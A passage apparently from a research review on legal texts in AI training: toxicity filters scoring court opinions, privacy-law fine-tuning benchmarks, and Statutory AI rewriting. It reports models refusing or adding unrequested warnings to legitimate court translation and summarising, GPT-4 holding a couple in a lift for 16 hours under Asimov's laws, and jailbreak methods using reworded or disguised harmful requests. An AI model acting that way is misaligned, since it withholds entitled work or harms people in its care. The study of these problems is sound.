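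The examples include a sentence from *Loving v. Virginia* (1967), in which the Court quotes the state's ban on interracial marriage in order to overturn it. Another comes from *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), in which the Court held that Black Americans descended from slaves could not be citizens. A third comes from *Hunter v. Erickson* (1969), in which the Court struck down a rule that made fair-housing laws harder to pass in Akron, Ohio, and observed that "the majority needs no protection against discrimination".

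| Sentence from | profanity-check | Perspective | Detoxify | Toxigen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hunter* | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| *Loving* | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| *Dred Scott* | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.54 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, all four filters would delete the *Loving* sentence. Profanity-check and Detoxify would keep the *Dred Scott* sentence. Perspective scores it at exactly 0.5, so the result would depend on rounding and on whether the rule was "0.5 or more" or "more than 0.5". Toxigen would delete all three sentences, and raising its cut-off to 0.6 would save only the one from *Dred Scott*.

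Every filter scored the *Loving* sentence as more toxic than the *Dred Scott* sentence, so no cut-off could remove the *Dred Scott* sentence and keep the other. Filtering could therefore remove a court's condemnation of a racist law from the training data while keeping a court's endorsement of one. However, Henderson and colleagues chose these sentences to illustrate the problem. A developer who dropped whole documents might get a different result, because the *Dred Scott* opinions run to more than two hundred pages and another sentence in them might well score above the cut-off.

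### How surrounding text changes the score

Henderson and colleagues also rescored the 5,000 sentences that Toxigen had rated most toxic, this time including up to two sentences from the opinion on each side. The average score fell by 55 to 57 points out of 100.

Some of these drops corrected mistakes, as when the score for a passage about public aid to religious schools fell from 0.77 to 0.01. Others hid real prejudice. In his dissent in *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), Justice Harlan argued against racial segregation but described the Chinese as a race too different to be allowed citizenship. Toxigen's score for that passage fell from 0.78 to 0.03. Because the researchers had picked the passages with the most extreme scores, almost any change to the text would have lowered the scores somewhat, but probably not by this much.

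Filtering by sentence would therefore delete more quotations, and filtering by paragraph would miss more abuse. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025) reports a similar pattern in three small language models. Given one sentence at a time, Llama 3 flagged 71% of the sentences in a hate-speech dataset, though only 38% were hateful. In longer prompts that mixed harmful and harmless sentences, the models missed more of the harmful ones as the prompts grew from 600 to 6,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The sentences came from social media and Wikipedia comments and appeared in random order, so the prompts lacked the structure of a court opinion.

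### Whether newer filters do better

Google will run Perspective only until 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Many of its likely replacements are language models that apply a written policy. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested four of these moderation systems and four general models on 300 social media posts containing slurs. Members of the targeted groups had judged whether each post used the slur as an insult or reclaimed it as a term of pride or friendship.

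Agreement between the systems and the human majority, measured by kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. WildGuard, which was designed to check conversations with chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. Adding definitions of the two senses to the prompt improved some systems and made two worse. ShieldGemma improved the most, but only because its scores fell for both insults and reclaimed uses.

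These models date mostly from 2024, and the strongest current ones probably do better. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (Yadav and Bhardwaj, 2026) uses pairs of sentences in a mixture of Hindi and English. In the main test, one sentence in each pair applied a slur to a woman and the other condemned calling women by that slur. The best simple classifier got both sentences right in 82% of these pairs. A frontier language model got every sentence right, but it had helped write the test, and the sentences followed fixed templates.

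None of these tests used court opinions. Developers also tend to filter pretraining data with fast classifiers to limit cost. The Dolma project, for example, used FastText, a very simple kind of classifier, to filter its open pretraining dataset. Fast filters also disagree with one another. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) describes a classifier that removed 45% of all sentences for low quality but left in 69% of the sentences that other filters had marked as harmful.

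### When models refuse to read the record

Developers also train chat models to decline harmful requests, which can make them refuse legitimate work on court records. Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court uses small language models on its own computers to draft translations and summaries. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports how often such models refuse to process the court's published criminal rulings.

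The researchers searched over 15,000 documents with a list of obscene, sexual and violent words and found 648 long passages. Three language models ranked these by severity, and the researchers kept the 100 most severe. Of these, 89 were about sexual offences or the abuse of children, and the rest were about physical violence. Versions in four languages and several ways of asking for a translation or summary brought the total to 5,200 prompts, and each model received every prompt three times. The table shows how often each model refused, and how often it did the work but added a warning about the content.

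| Model | Refused to summarise | Refused to translate | Warning on summary | Warning on translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 14.7% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.2% | 6.4% | 3.7% | 9.4% |
| Apertus 70B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 10.5% | 8.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.2% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The target language made a large difference. Llama refused 13.6% of translations into French but 1.9% of those into German, and Gemma added a warning to 41.2% of translations into English. About a quarter of the variation came from chance, since the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time.

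In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) tested smaller models on less extreme material: 1,652 paragraphs of facts from 200 Swiss criminal judgments. Asked to extract the key information, Llama 3.1 8B refused 12.5% of the French paragraphs, 18.8% of the English and 25.6% of the German. When told at the start of the prompt that the user worked for a national supreme court, it refused 69.0% of the English paragraphs. Gemma 4 and Qwen3 refused no more than 0.5% of paragraphs in any language, so a developer can largely avoid the problem by choosing a different model.

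The choice matters for training data because developers can use language models to write headnotes for free opinions. If a model refused, opinions on rape and child abuse would be the most likely to lack headnotes, which would add another selection effect to the record. Warnings could also do damage by putting a company's comments into a summary of what a court decided.

### Whether court standards suit training data

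As with privacy, Henderson and colleagues propose the courts' standard as a minimum. Developers would remove slurs used as insults and keep quoted ones. But courts print slurs for readers who know they are reading a court opinion. Pretraining gives a quoted slur the same weight as any other word, so an opinion that condemns a clerk for calling a patient a slur also trains the model to produce that slur after "the clerk called the patient a".

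In that sentence the slur is the accurate next word, and the model also learns that such words appear in accounts of abuse. The danger is greater when the model sees the slur without the account. Henderson and colleagues note that models like those they trained read at most 512 tokens at once, so a long quotation could fill the whole passage and the model would learn it as direct speech. Current models read far longer passages, which makes the courts' standard more reasonable for opinions. Longer passages help less with court filings, because an exhibit may reproduce pages of threatening messages without any comment from a judge.

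Courts also need exact wording more than developers usually do, because a harassment claim may depend on the word used. A model doesn't need to read an insult to learn that clerks must not insult patients. Developers could replace slurs with a neutral placeholder, but a model that had never read the words would struggle to recognise them when a user typed them. A model can also learn to rely on the placeholder instead of the rest of the text. In a dataset that Yadav and Bhardwaj examined, someone had replaced offensive terms with codes, and every comment containing a code was labelled misogynistic.

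The courts' standard misses prejudice expressed politely. A filter that removed only insults would keep the *Dred Scott* sentence, which states its racism as a point of law. Deleting the decision would be a poor remedy, because later law on citizenship responds to it. It would be more useful to add a note that the decision is no longer good law, as with other overruled decisions.

Court records also provide less material for training a filter on slurs than on names. A pseudonym shows that a judge decided to hide a name, but most judges print slurs in full, so there are few examples of judges withholding them. A developer would instead need labels that show whether each sentence is the judge's own or a quotation. Until such a filter exists, leaving modern judicial opinions unfiltered is probably safer than running the tools that Henderson and colleagues tested, since judges seldom use slurs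 in their own voice.

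## Training models on legal rules and on cases

Besides filtering what models read, researchers have fine-tuned them on verdicts. They describe a situation, ask the model whether the law allows it, and train it to answer correctly. Most of this work concerns privacy law, and most of it describes each situation in terms of contextual integrity.

### The clerk's call in formal terms

Contextual integrity describes a flow of information with five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information passes, such as consent, confidentiality or a stated purpose. Fan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *GOLDCOIN*, write each legal norm as a formula over these parameters, roughly as follows:

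(sender has role A) ∧ (recipient has role B) ∧ (subject has role C) ∧ (information is of type T) ∧ (conditions Ω hold) → permit or forbid

The sign ∧ means "and", so every part must match before the norm gives a result. The formula uses roles because the same person has different duties in different settings, for example as a doctor at work and as a father at home. The table applies the five parameters to the hospital clerk and then changes them one at a time.

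| Parameter | The clerk's call | A change that alters the result |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | A clerk acting for the hospital | A workmate who overheard the diagnosis: HIPAA does not apply |
| Recipient | The patient's employer | The sister who manages the patient's medicines: permitted, within limits |
| Subject | The patient | The caller, asking about their own record: permitted |
| Information type | The diagnosis | The patient's floor and general condition: permitted unless the patient has objected |
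| Transmission principle | A reply to a phone call, without consent | A signed authorisation: permitted |

For each flow, Fan and colleagues ask whether HIPAA covers it (applicability) and whether HIPAA permits it (compliance). Because several clauses can apply to the same flow, they count it as permitted if at least one clause permits it and none forbids it, and as forbidden otherwise. This rule suits HIPAA, under which a hospital may not disclose information about a patient unless a provision allows it. It would work badly for ordinary conduct, most of which is lawful without a clause permitting it.

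In Nissenbaum's theory, norms come from social expectations as well as from law. Fan and colleagues used only law because expectations are subjective and hard to define. Under their scheme, the workmate's canteen gossip therefore falls outside HIPAA and gets no verdict, although it would probably be a breach of privacy under the full theory.

### Turning clauses into stories

Court decisions that apply HIPAA are scarce, so Fan and colleagues had GPT-4 write cases from the regulation, a method they call GoldCoin. They divided the part of the federal regulations that contains the Privacy Rule into 691 norms. Each norm is a lowest-level subsection joined to the headings and text above it. GPT-4 classified 269 of the norms as permitting a disclosure and 40 as forbidding one. The rest set conditions, exceptions or definitions.

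Each of these 309 norms was the basis for a story of 200 to 500 words. One norm protects whistleblowers, and in its story a nurse sends patients' records to the state health department because her hospital is not sterilising its surgical instruments. HIPAA permits that disclosure. In another story, a clinic administrator sells a patient's record to a drug company, which HIPAA forbids.

Software discarded stories that lacked a required element, such as a recipient, and stories for which GPT-4 had cited a different clause from the seed or reached a verdict that contradicted it. It ranked the remaining stories by how much their wording overlapped with that of the others and kept one per norm. The paper says the software kept the stories with the highest overlap to increase variety, which sounds like the reverse of what was intended. Two experts reviewed the 309 stories and agreed with the verdict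 in 99% of them. Without the filters and the ranking, the two best models each scored about five points lower on the main test.

Fan and colleagues fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They used the 309 stories to teach compliance and added 309 real privacy cases that fall outside HIPAA to teach applicability. The test material came from Harvard's scans of American case law and included 107 decisions that involve the Privacy Rule and 107 that do not. GPT-4 turned the HIPAA decisions into short narratives, and two people with training in privacy law removed any remaining court analysis.

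After training, Llama 2 13B classified 213 of the 214 applicability cases correctly, up from 195 before. But the printed examples differ in style. The HIPAA case reads like a magazine story about an elderly woman, while the case outside HIPAA is full of filing dates and statute numbers. If the other cases look similar, the model could have learned to recognise GPT-4's prose instead of judging whether HIPAA applies.

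### Scores on the real court cases

Compliance is the harder task, and accuracy is a misleading way to measure it. Fan and colleagues' scores for each verdict imply that courts found the disclosure lawful in 87 of the 107 test cases. A program that always answered "permit" would be right 81.3% of the time, more often than any GoldCoin model (69.2% to 79.4%) or GPT-4 (78.5%).

Macro-F1 avoids this problem. It calculates F1 separately for "permit" and "forbid" and averages the two, so a model that always answers "permit" gets zero for "forbid" and a Macro-F1 of 44.8%. The table compares the models before training and after each of three kinds of fine-tuning.

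| Model | No further training | Statute text only | Stories, verdict only | Stories with worked steps (GoldCoin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPT 7B | 40.8% | 32.4% | 56.5% | 58.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 47.1% | 41.7% | 53.7% | 59.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.0% | 43.2% | 51.8% | 67.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 56.7% | 59.8% | 62.4% | 64.8% |

GoldCoin training raised all four models' scores by 8 to 18 points. Mistral came close to GPT-4, which scored 65.3% when asked directly and 67.7% when asked to work step by step. But the test contains only 20 forbidden disclosures, so a few cases can shift these figures by several points. Llama 2 7B had the highest accuracy of the four after training but caught only 5 of the 20. Mistral caught 13, though a hospital would probably still consider 7 missed violations too many.

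Before any training, Mistral identified 18 of the 20 forbidden disclosures, but only because it called most cases forbidden, including 51 of the 87 lawful ones. GoldCoin taught it that HIPAA permits many disclosures. It may only have learned to answer "permit" more often, since that is the answer for 87% of the training stories. To check, Fan and colleagues added stories about forbidden disclosures until the two verdicts were equally common. Mistral's score fell by about two points and Llama 2 13B's rose by about one, so the imbalance explains little of the gain.

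### Statute text against cases

For the statute-only version, Fan and colleagues trained the model to recite a section when given its number. This lowered three of the four compliance scores by 5 to 8 points and raised the fourth by 3. No applicability score rose by more than 2 points, and MPT's fell by nearly 11. Llama 2 7B became much stricter after this training and permitted only 31 of the 87 lawful disclosures.

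The comparison is biased towards the stories, however, because the GoldCoin models practised the task in the test, judging situations, while the other models practised reciting sections of the statute. GoldCoin's worked answers also quote the relevant clause, so its models read the statute too. The experiment therefore shows that models learn more from a clause with an example than from the clause alone, but not that cases can replace rules.

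The worked steps have the model list the contextual integrity parameters, cite the clause and then give the verdict. Leaving out the list of parameters lowered scores by about 3 to 6 points. Even with the list, the models often cited the wrong clause. Llama 2 13B found the right clause in 53% of the test cases but reached the right verdict in 77%, so in at least 23% of the cases it reached the right verdict without finding the right clause.

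Fan and colleagues also based each story on a single norm. They acknowledge that real disputes often depend on several clauses that refer to one another.

*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) later compared rules with cases outside the law, using statutes and precedents as an analogy for how companies teach models to refuse dangerous requests. The researchers fine-tuned two small models on 500 harmful requests with reasoned answers. In one version, the reasoning followed detailed written rules for each type of harm. In the other, it followed a short instruction to consider social norms and the law, along with example cases.

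The versions trained with cases resisted attacks better. In one attack, software repeatedly rewords a harmful request to get the model to comply. This attack succeeded against Llama 3 8B 38.0% of the time after training with detailed rules and 30.5% after training with cases. For the other model, Deepthought-8B, the rates were closer, at 79.9% and 78.6%. The case-trained models also refused fewer harmless requests. Jin and colleagues conclude that examples generalise better than long lists of rules, but they shortened the rules and added the cases at the same time, so either change could explain the result.

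### PrivaCI-Bench

GoldCoin covers one American regulation. Li and colleagues reused its court cases in PrivaCI-Bench and added material on the GDPR and the EU AI Act, though with very uneven proportions of permitted and prohibited cases. A benchmark that spans several laws has to match different terms for the same party, because a case names a company while the GDPR refers to a "controller". To connect such terms, they used GPT-4o to help build two networks, one linking 8,993 roles and the other 7,875 kinds of personal information, from specific terms to general ones.

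The benchmark has two kinds of question. One asks for a verdict, and the other is multiple choice with four options, on details such as who the sender is or what type of information is being passed. On the multiple-choice questions, the models averaged about 90% when the wrong answers were far in meaning from the right one, and about 60% when they were close.

Verdicts improved when Li and colleagues gave the models the correct parameters, and improved further when they added the correct clause. Having software look up the clause worked much less well. It raised the scores of all three small models on HIPAA, but on the GDPR it lowered Mistral 7B from 72.3% to 43.4% and Llama 3.1 8B from 85.3% to 76.6%. As with the GoldCoin models, matching an ordinary description to the right clause was harder than using the clause once it was supplied.

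### Context Reasoner

For Context Reasoner, Hu and colleagues used 80% of PrivaCI-Bench's 6,348 cases for training and 20% for testing. They started from OpenThinker-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that had learned step-by-step reasoning from 114,000 worked problems, mostly in mathematics and programming. They then trained it on the legal cases in two stages.

First, DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, wrote out its reasoning on the training cases. A checking program kept the answers that were relevant and reached the right verdict, and Hu and colleagues fine-tuned OpenThinker on these. They then used reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to score higher. The score was 1 if the final verdict matched the label and 0 if it did not, regardless of whether the reasoning was sound or the model cited the right article.

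| Model | GDPR | HIPAA | EU AI Act | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 88.05% | 76.74% | 47.16% | 70.65% |
| OpenThinker-7B | 87.26% | 81.39% | 70.50% | 79.71% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.67% | 87.71% | 81.20% | 86.52% |
| After worked reasoning | 91.71% | 86.04% | 84.33% | 87.36% |
| After reinforcement learning | 92.19% | 88.37% | 84.33% | 88.29% |

Hu and colleagues report a gain of 17.64 points over Qwen. About half of this comes from OpenThinker's earlier training on mathematics and programming, and the legal training added the other 8.58 points. The legal training also let a small model outperform the much larger model used to train it.

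The average gives each law equal weight, although the test sets differ greatly in size. *ContextLens* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which used the same split, reports 628 GDPR cases and 600 AI Act scenarios. The HIPAA percentages fit a set of only 43. Converted into numbers of cases, the gain from legal training is 117 correct verdicts, 83 of them on the AI Act. The AI Act scenarios all come from combinations of answers to one online questionnaire, so the test scenarios closely resemble the training ones. Reinforcement learning accounts for only four of the 117, three on the GDPR and one on HIPAA.

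Part of the gain may also be unrelated to law. Hu and colleagues cut off every answer at 2,048 tokens. OpenThinker's answers averaged 1,424 tokens before training, so some of the longer ones may have been cut off before reaching a verdict. After training, its answers averaged about 600 tokens.

Newer models gained less. Qwen3-8B scored 85.92% before legal training and 87.77% after both stages, though it got one fewer HIPAA case right. Qwen3-32B scored 86.33% with no legal training. Current models are far more capable than any of these, so they may already have learned much of what this method teaches.

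### Whether the verdicts depend on the law

One of the printed GDPR examples describes an estate agency that collected personal data "without a legal basis" and failed to delete a person's data in time when asked. The model answers that this breaches the GDPR and correctly cites the articles on legal basis and on deletion. But "without a legal basis" is the conclusion a regulator reaches after examining the facts, so a model that has only learned to notice such phrases would give the same verdict.

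Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdict Without the Rule*, tested how much a model's verdicts depend on the rule it is given. They used OmniCompliance-100K, a newer dataset whose labels come from enforcement texts. They gave five models up to 200 cases from each of 20 areas of law and company policy, then ran every case again with the rule deleted, replaced by one from another area, or reversed by changing "must" to "must not".

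Deleting the rule changed 5.3% of the verdicts, reversing it changed 7.0%, and replacing it changed 8.2%. The four general-purpose models were right 90% to 92% of the time with the rule, and their accuracy without it stayed within four points of that. The fifth model, a safety filter called Llama Guard 3, labeled almost everything compliant and scored 51%.

Sadhu and colleagues attribute the result mainly to easy cases, in which the facts alone settle the answer. Each general-purpose model judged between 94 and 187 cases correctly with the rule but wrongly without it. These cases are more useful for testing a model trained on law, because a high score on the rest could reflect general knowledge. Hu and colleagues do not report an equivalent check for Context Reasoner.

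### Successors that use more structure

*ContextLens* replaces training with a fixed procedure. Li and colleagues divide a regulation into four levels, from its scope through special conditions and ordinary provisions to general principles. A language model answers questions about each level with "yes", "no" or "not sure", and ordinary software combines the answers. If two levels conflict, the more specific one prevails. Li and colleagues report that this procedure outperformed every existing method, including Context Reasoner, on the GDPR and AI Act cases.

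However, the AI Act comparison gives ContextLens an advantage, because ContextLens asks the model the questions from the same questionnaire that produced the test scenarios and follows its branches to a verdict. This helps it recover the answers behind each scenario, which a trained model has to infer without those questions.

The "not sure" answers are also useful. Li and colleagues found that nearly every case in the benchmark lacks a fact that could change the result. A model that has learned to choose between "permitted" and "prohibited" gets no practice in asking for such facts. For example, someone who accepts a chatbot's terms of service seems to have given valid consent but may be a child who needs a parent's permission. In the hospital case, the missing fact might be whether the employer had asked the hospital to examine staff for workplace safety.

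*Context Reasoner* has also led to work on making more training data. *Safety Compliance* (2025) describes a related model, Compliance Reasoner, that writes GDPR and AI Act cases from existing examples of unsafe requests. Three doctoral students gave the new cases average scores above 95% for alignment, coherence and relevance. The students were rating how the cases read, and a court or regulator might still disagree with the verdicts.

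### Laws outside the training set

Hu and colleagues trained on all three laws together, so their compliance scores do not show how the model would do on a fourth law. The model did improve on other kinds of questions, with its score rising from 63.54% to 72.52% on LegalBench, a collection of 162 legal reasoning tasks, and from 68.42% to 70.47% on MMLU, a general knowledge test covering 57 subjects. In Chinese criminal cases, it improved by 6.60 points at predicting charges and 9.24 points at predicting prison terms.

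These gains are measured against OpenThinker, which may make them look larger than they are. OpenThinker's reasoning training had made it worse at identifying senders, recipients and subjects in PrivaCI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, where it scored 60.69%, compared with 72.17% for the original Qwen model. Legal training raised that score to 75.33%. Some of the improvement on other tests could also come from recovering lost ability, but Hu and colleagues do not report the original model's LegalBench and MMLU scores.

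Reinforcement learning added nothing on MMLU. On LegalBench it appears to add almost three points, yet none of the four task categories Hu and colleagues list changed by more than 0.4. The gain must come from tasks they do not list, or one of the totals is wrong. The worked reasoning alone had already raised the LegalBench score to 69.67%, which is the safer figure to use.

Two studies address transfer between bodies of law more directly. In *Cross-Domain Data Selection and Augmentation for Automatic Compliance Detection*, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026) trained older, smaller models to decide whether a text satisfies a legal requirement. The source data were contract clauses paired with GDPR requirements, and the target data were a small set on HIPAA's security and privacy provisions. The models had F1 scores of 0.78 to 0.86 on the GDPR and at most 0.56 on HIPAA. They interpret the lower HIPAA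 scores as poor transfer from the GDPR, but they present the figures as tests within a single law, so it is unclear what the HIPAA models were trained on.

In their next experiment, which is clearer, they added GDPR examples to the HIPAA training data and varied how many they added and how they chose them. Adding all the GDPR data gave an F1 of 0.70, while adding only the half whose language most resembled the HIPAA text gave 0.87. Another selection method gave 0.81 with 5% of the data and 0.63 with 75%.

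The examples show why only some of the material helped. A clause about shutting down inactive sessions matched HIPAA's requirement for automatic logoff, which describes the same precaution. A clause that began "An Incident may include but not be limited to" matched a HIPAA sentence about patient information only because both contain the same stock phrase. Similar legal wording can therefore lead a model to match unrelated rules.

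Models transferred less well from rules to court decisions. *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to answer questions about financial regulations. The training improved every model on those regulations, but only one also improved on Australian case law. A version of Gemma 2 kept giving the terse answers it had learned from the regulations, and covered almost none of the obligations in the long judicial passages. The paper recommends building separate training data for each regulatory regime. The test changed the country, the subject and the type of document at once, so it can't show which of these caused the failure.

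### Judging a disclosure and making one

In all these tests, a model judges what someone else disclosed, whereas a system at the hospital switchboard would have to decide what to say. According to *PrivAct* (2026), earlier work, including that of Hu and colleagues, taught models to understand regulations but largely did not explore how to make them act in line with privacy norms. *PrivAct* proposes training several cooperating models on preferences about what to disclose, so that they learn to protect privacy while doing other work.

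PrivacyLens is a benchmark of 493 scenarios drawn from privacy regulations such as HIPAA, norms supplied by members of the public, and privacy research. It gives a model tools and a task, then checks whether the model's final email or message reveals something the recipient should not know. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), a dissertation that includes training in contextual integrity, reports that this training transfers better to outside benchmarks in larger models, and recommends collecting more varied examples labelled by people.

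Later training can also undo good behaviour. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) used PrivacyLens and a test of what models reveal from memory, and found that fine-tuning on harmless-looking data can break a model's ability to judge which disclosures suit which setting. A hospital that took a model trained on the Privacy Rule and fine-tuned it on its own booking records would therefore need to retest how the model answers the employer's call.

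## Giving a model statutes as written principles

A hospital could also leave the model's training unchanged and show it the law each time it answers. Software finds the legal articles relevant to a request, and the model drafts a reply, criticises the draft using those articles and rewrites it.

Researchers at Anthropic described this way of criticising and rewriting answers in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They gave a model requests meant to draw out harmful answers, such as one for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, then told it to identify what was harmful in its reply and rewrite the reply to remove it. They did this four times for each request, each time using one of 16 principles picked at random. They had chosen the principles themselves, in what they called an ad hoc manner. They then fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers.

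### Fourteen articles of the French Penal Code

In *Statutory AI*, Delage, Canu and colleagues (2026) kept the procedure but replaced the principles with criminal law. They picked articles of the French Penal Code by hand for five themes and translated them into English. Six articles cover fraud, five cover violence, and one each covers discrimination, disclosure of confidential information, and the abuse of vulnerable people. The confidentiality article is 226-13, the rule on professional secrecy that would apply to the hospital clerk in Lyon.

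Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash first assigned each request to one or more themes, or to none. The model under test then answered the request without guidance. The researchers showed it the articles for the assigned themes, asked whether its answer could lead to a violation of any of them, "even minimally", and then told it to rewrite the answer. They did this only once because the model saw all the relevant articles together.

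The requests came from a dataset described in *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which contains harmful requests disguised with tricks collected from real chatbot users. In one request, the user says a woman has agreed to take part in memory research and asks the model to fill in the details of her therapy sessions. Delage and colleagues chose this dataset because Gemini 2.5 Flash already refused blunter requests.

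The test ran three models on 1,000 requests, and GPT-5 judged whether each answer was harmful. For comparison, the test also included four rounds of Anthropic's 2022 procedure, without the fine-tuning. The table shows the share of harmful answers.

| Model | First answer | After Constitutional AI | After Statutory AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 14.5% | 3.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.6% | 29.5% | 21.8% |
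| Qwen 30B | 57.3% | 14.9% | 5.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash, as a second judge, counted more harmful answers in all nine cases but ranked the methods in the same order.

### Whether the law did the work

Anthropic's principles lowered the harm rates by 42 to 51 points, and the statutes lowered them by a further 8 to 11. The two methods differed in several ways besides the source of the principles, and any of these differences could explain the extra reduction.

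In their rewriting instructions, Delage and colleagues told the model to leave out anything that might encourage harm, "even in a fictional or creative context". The rewriting instruction printed in *Constitutional AI* lists harmful, unethical and illegal content but does not mention fiction. Disguised requests often rely on an invented scenario, so the added phrase blocks a common trick even without the Penal Code.

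The articles also fitted the test unusually well. Delage and colleagues took their themes from the dataset and added articles on offences that turn up in such requests, so their "fraud" articles also cover computer intrusion and bomb hoaxes. They tested the method only on requests within those themes, which they estimate cover roughly 80% of the dataset. The method has no articles for the rest, which include requests about assisted murder, false history and sexual content.

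Suppose this remaining fifth would have produced harmful answers at the original rate, since nothing would have corrected them, and that Anthropic's principles worked as well there as elsewhere. Gemini's overall harm rate would then be about 15.3% with statutes, slightly higher than the 14.5% with Anthropic's principles. Qwen's would be about 15.5% against 14.9%, and Mistral's about 34% against 29.5%. Adding more articles would narrow this gap, since French law covers some of the missing harms, such as murder, but it would not help with harms that no statute covers.

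Delage and colleagues did not run a full comparison in which the model saw only the name of the theme. They say success depended mainly on identifying the harm correctly, which the sorting step does. They mention preliminary evidence that the full articles help, especially with weaker models, but give no figures.

Other experiments suggest that the text of a principle may matter less than one would expect. The Anthropic researchers found that using more principles did not significantly change how harmless the rewritten answers were. For large models, asking for a rewrite straight away worked almost as well as asking for criticism first. *Reflect* (2026) describes a related problem with a method in which models correct their own answers. Unless the researchers showed the model its principles at each step, it sometimes judged its work by norms it had probably learned in earlier training. A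 model that has already learned that fraud is wrong might therefore rewrite an answer in much the same way without seeing the article on fraud.

The test also contained no harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would have got a perfect safety score. Delage and colleagues told the judges to mark down evasive answers in a separate comparison score, but that score is exactly 100 minus the harm rate in every case, so it adds no information about usefulness. Needless refusal is a serious risk with this kind of material. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, a model whose safety training used only harmful requests refused 54.4% of harmless ones that resembled them, compared with 1.6% for a model that had also trained on harmless requests. The same dataset includes 250 harmless requests for testing this, which Delage and colleagues could have used. One of them, written in the style of a disguised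 attack, is a question about why left-handed people might face bias at work.

A fairer experiment would use the same rewriting instruction and number of rounds, and change only the text given to the model: nothing, the name of the theme, the right articles, or articles from the wrong theme. It would also include cases where the law differs from the model's habits. For example, the Privacy Rule normally lets a hospital tell a caller who asks for a patient by name that the patient is stable, even if the caller is the patient's employer. A cautious model would probably refuse, so giving the information would be much better evidence that it had followed the rule.

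### How to read a vague rule

A model that has the right article still has to interpret it. Article 226-13 applies to a "person" who holds confidential information because of their job, which literally excludes software that answers a hospital's telephones. But the article might cover that software if the model interprets it according to its purpose, which is to let patients confide in the people who treat them.

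*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) studies how models make such choices. In one example, GPT-4 ran a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. The researchers told it that a deadly virus had put the city under lockdown and that a couple wanted to go down to the lobby. GPT-4 shut the doors and was still holding the couple after 16 hours. It had counted the danger outside as harm and given much less weight to the harm of being locked in.

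To measure how often models disagree about a rule, He and colleagues took 56 principles from the constitution that Anthropic published in 2023. They asked five open models whether chatbot replies in real conversations complied with each one. They used 1,000 conversations for the full set of rules and 5,000 for the five rules that caused the most disagreement. Their measure was entropy:

H = −(p log₂ p + q log₂ q)

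Here p is the share of models that answered "yes" and q the share that answered "no". Entropy is 0 when all five agree, 0.72 when they split four to one, and 0.97 when they split three to two.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the conversations, and for a rule about recognising everyone's right to equality, this happened in 94% of them. Some of this disagreement probably comes from the way He and colleagues reworded the rules. Anthropic had written them for choosing the better of two answers, and the researchers turned each into a requirement for every answer. If someone asks a chatbot for a recipe, it is easy to say which of two replies shows more respect for equality, or that neither does. It is much harder to say whether a single reply meets the requirement that it "must clearly recognise" a right to equality. Anthropic has since replaced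 that constitution. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), the new one explains when clear rules work better and when a model should use its judgement.

Courts have developed conventions, called canons of construction, for reading unclear statutes. He and colleagues turned twelve of these into instructions for a model, mostly based on *Reading Law*, a 2012 book by Justice Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner. One is to keep to the plain meaning of the words, and another is to serve the purpose behind them. Narrower ones include reading a list as excluding whatever it leaves out and letting a specific provision prevail over a general one.

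With no instruction, the average entropy on the five most disputed rules ranged from 0.56 to 0.81. With the best instruction for each rule, it fell to between 0.40 and 0.57. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because they are the best of twelve attempts on the same conversations. Telling the models to give every word some effect reduced disagreement on all five rules, from an average of 0.67 to 0.52. Telling them to read for purpose reduced it on four rules and made no clear difference on the fifth.

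A developer would still have to decide which canon to use. The American legal scholar Karl Llewellyn pointed out in 1950 that nearly every canon has an opposing one. A study by He and colleagues found that telling a model to follow a rule's plain meaning often reversed its verdict, as did telling it to follow the rule's purpose. All five models leaned towards broad readings by default, so leaving out the instruction does not make a model neutral.

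### Rewriting the rule

Legislatures and agencies can also deal with a vague rule by amending it. He et al. imitated this by having one model judge replies twelve times, once under each approach, while a smaller model rewrote the rule to bring the verdicts closer together. In one version, they trained the smaller model with reinforcement learning, rewarding both agreement and similarity to the original wording. The table gives the average entropy for the rewrites they selected, measured on 5,000 conversations not used for the rewriting.

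| Subject | Original duty | Rewritten duty | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy, reputation, property | Respect these rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Torture and cruelty | Discourage and oppose them | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
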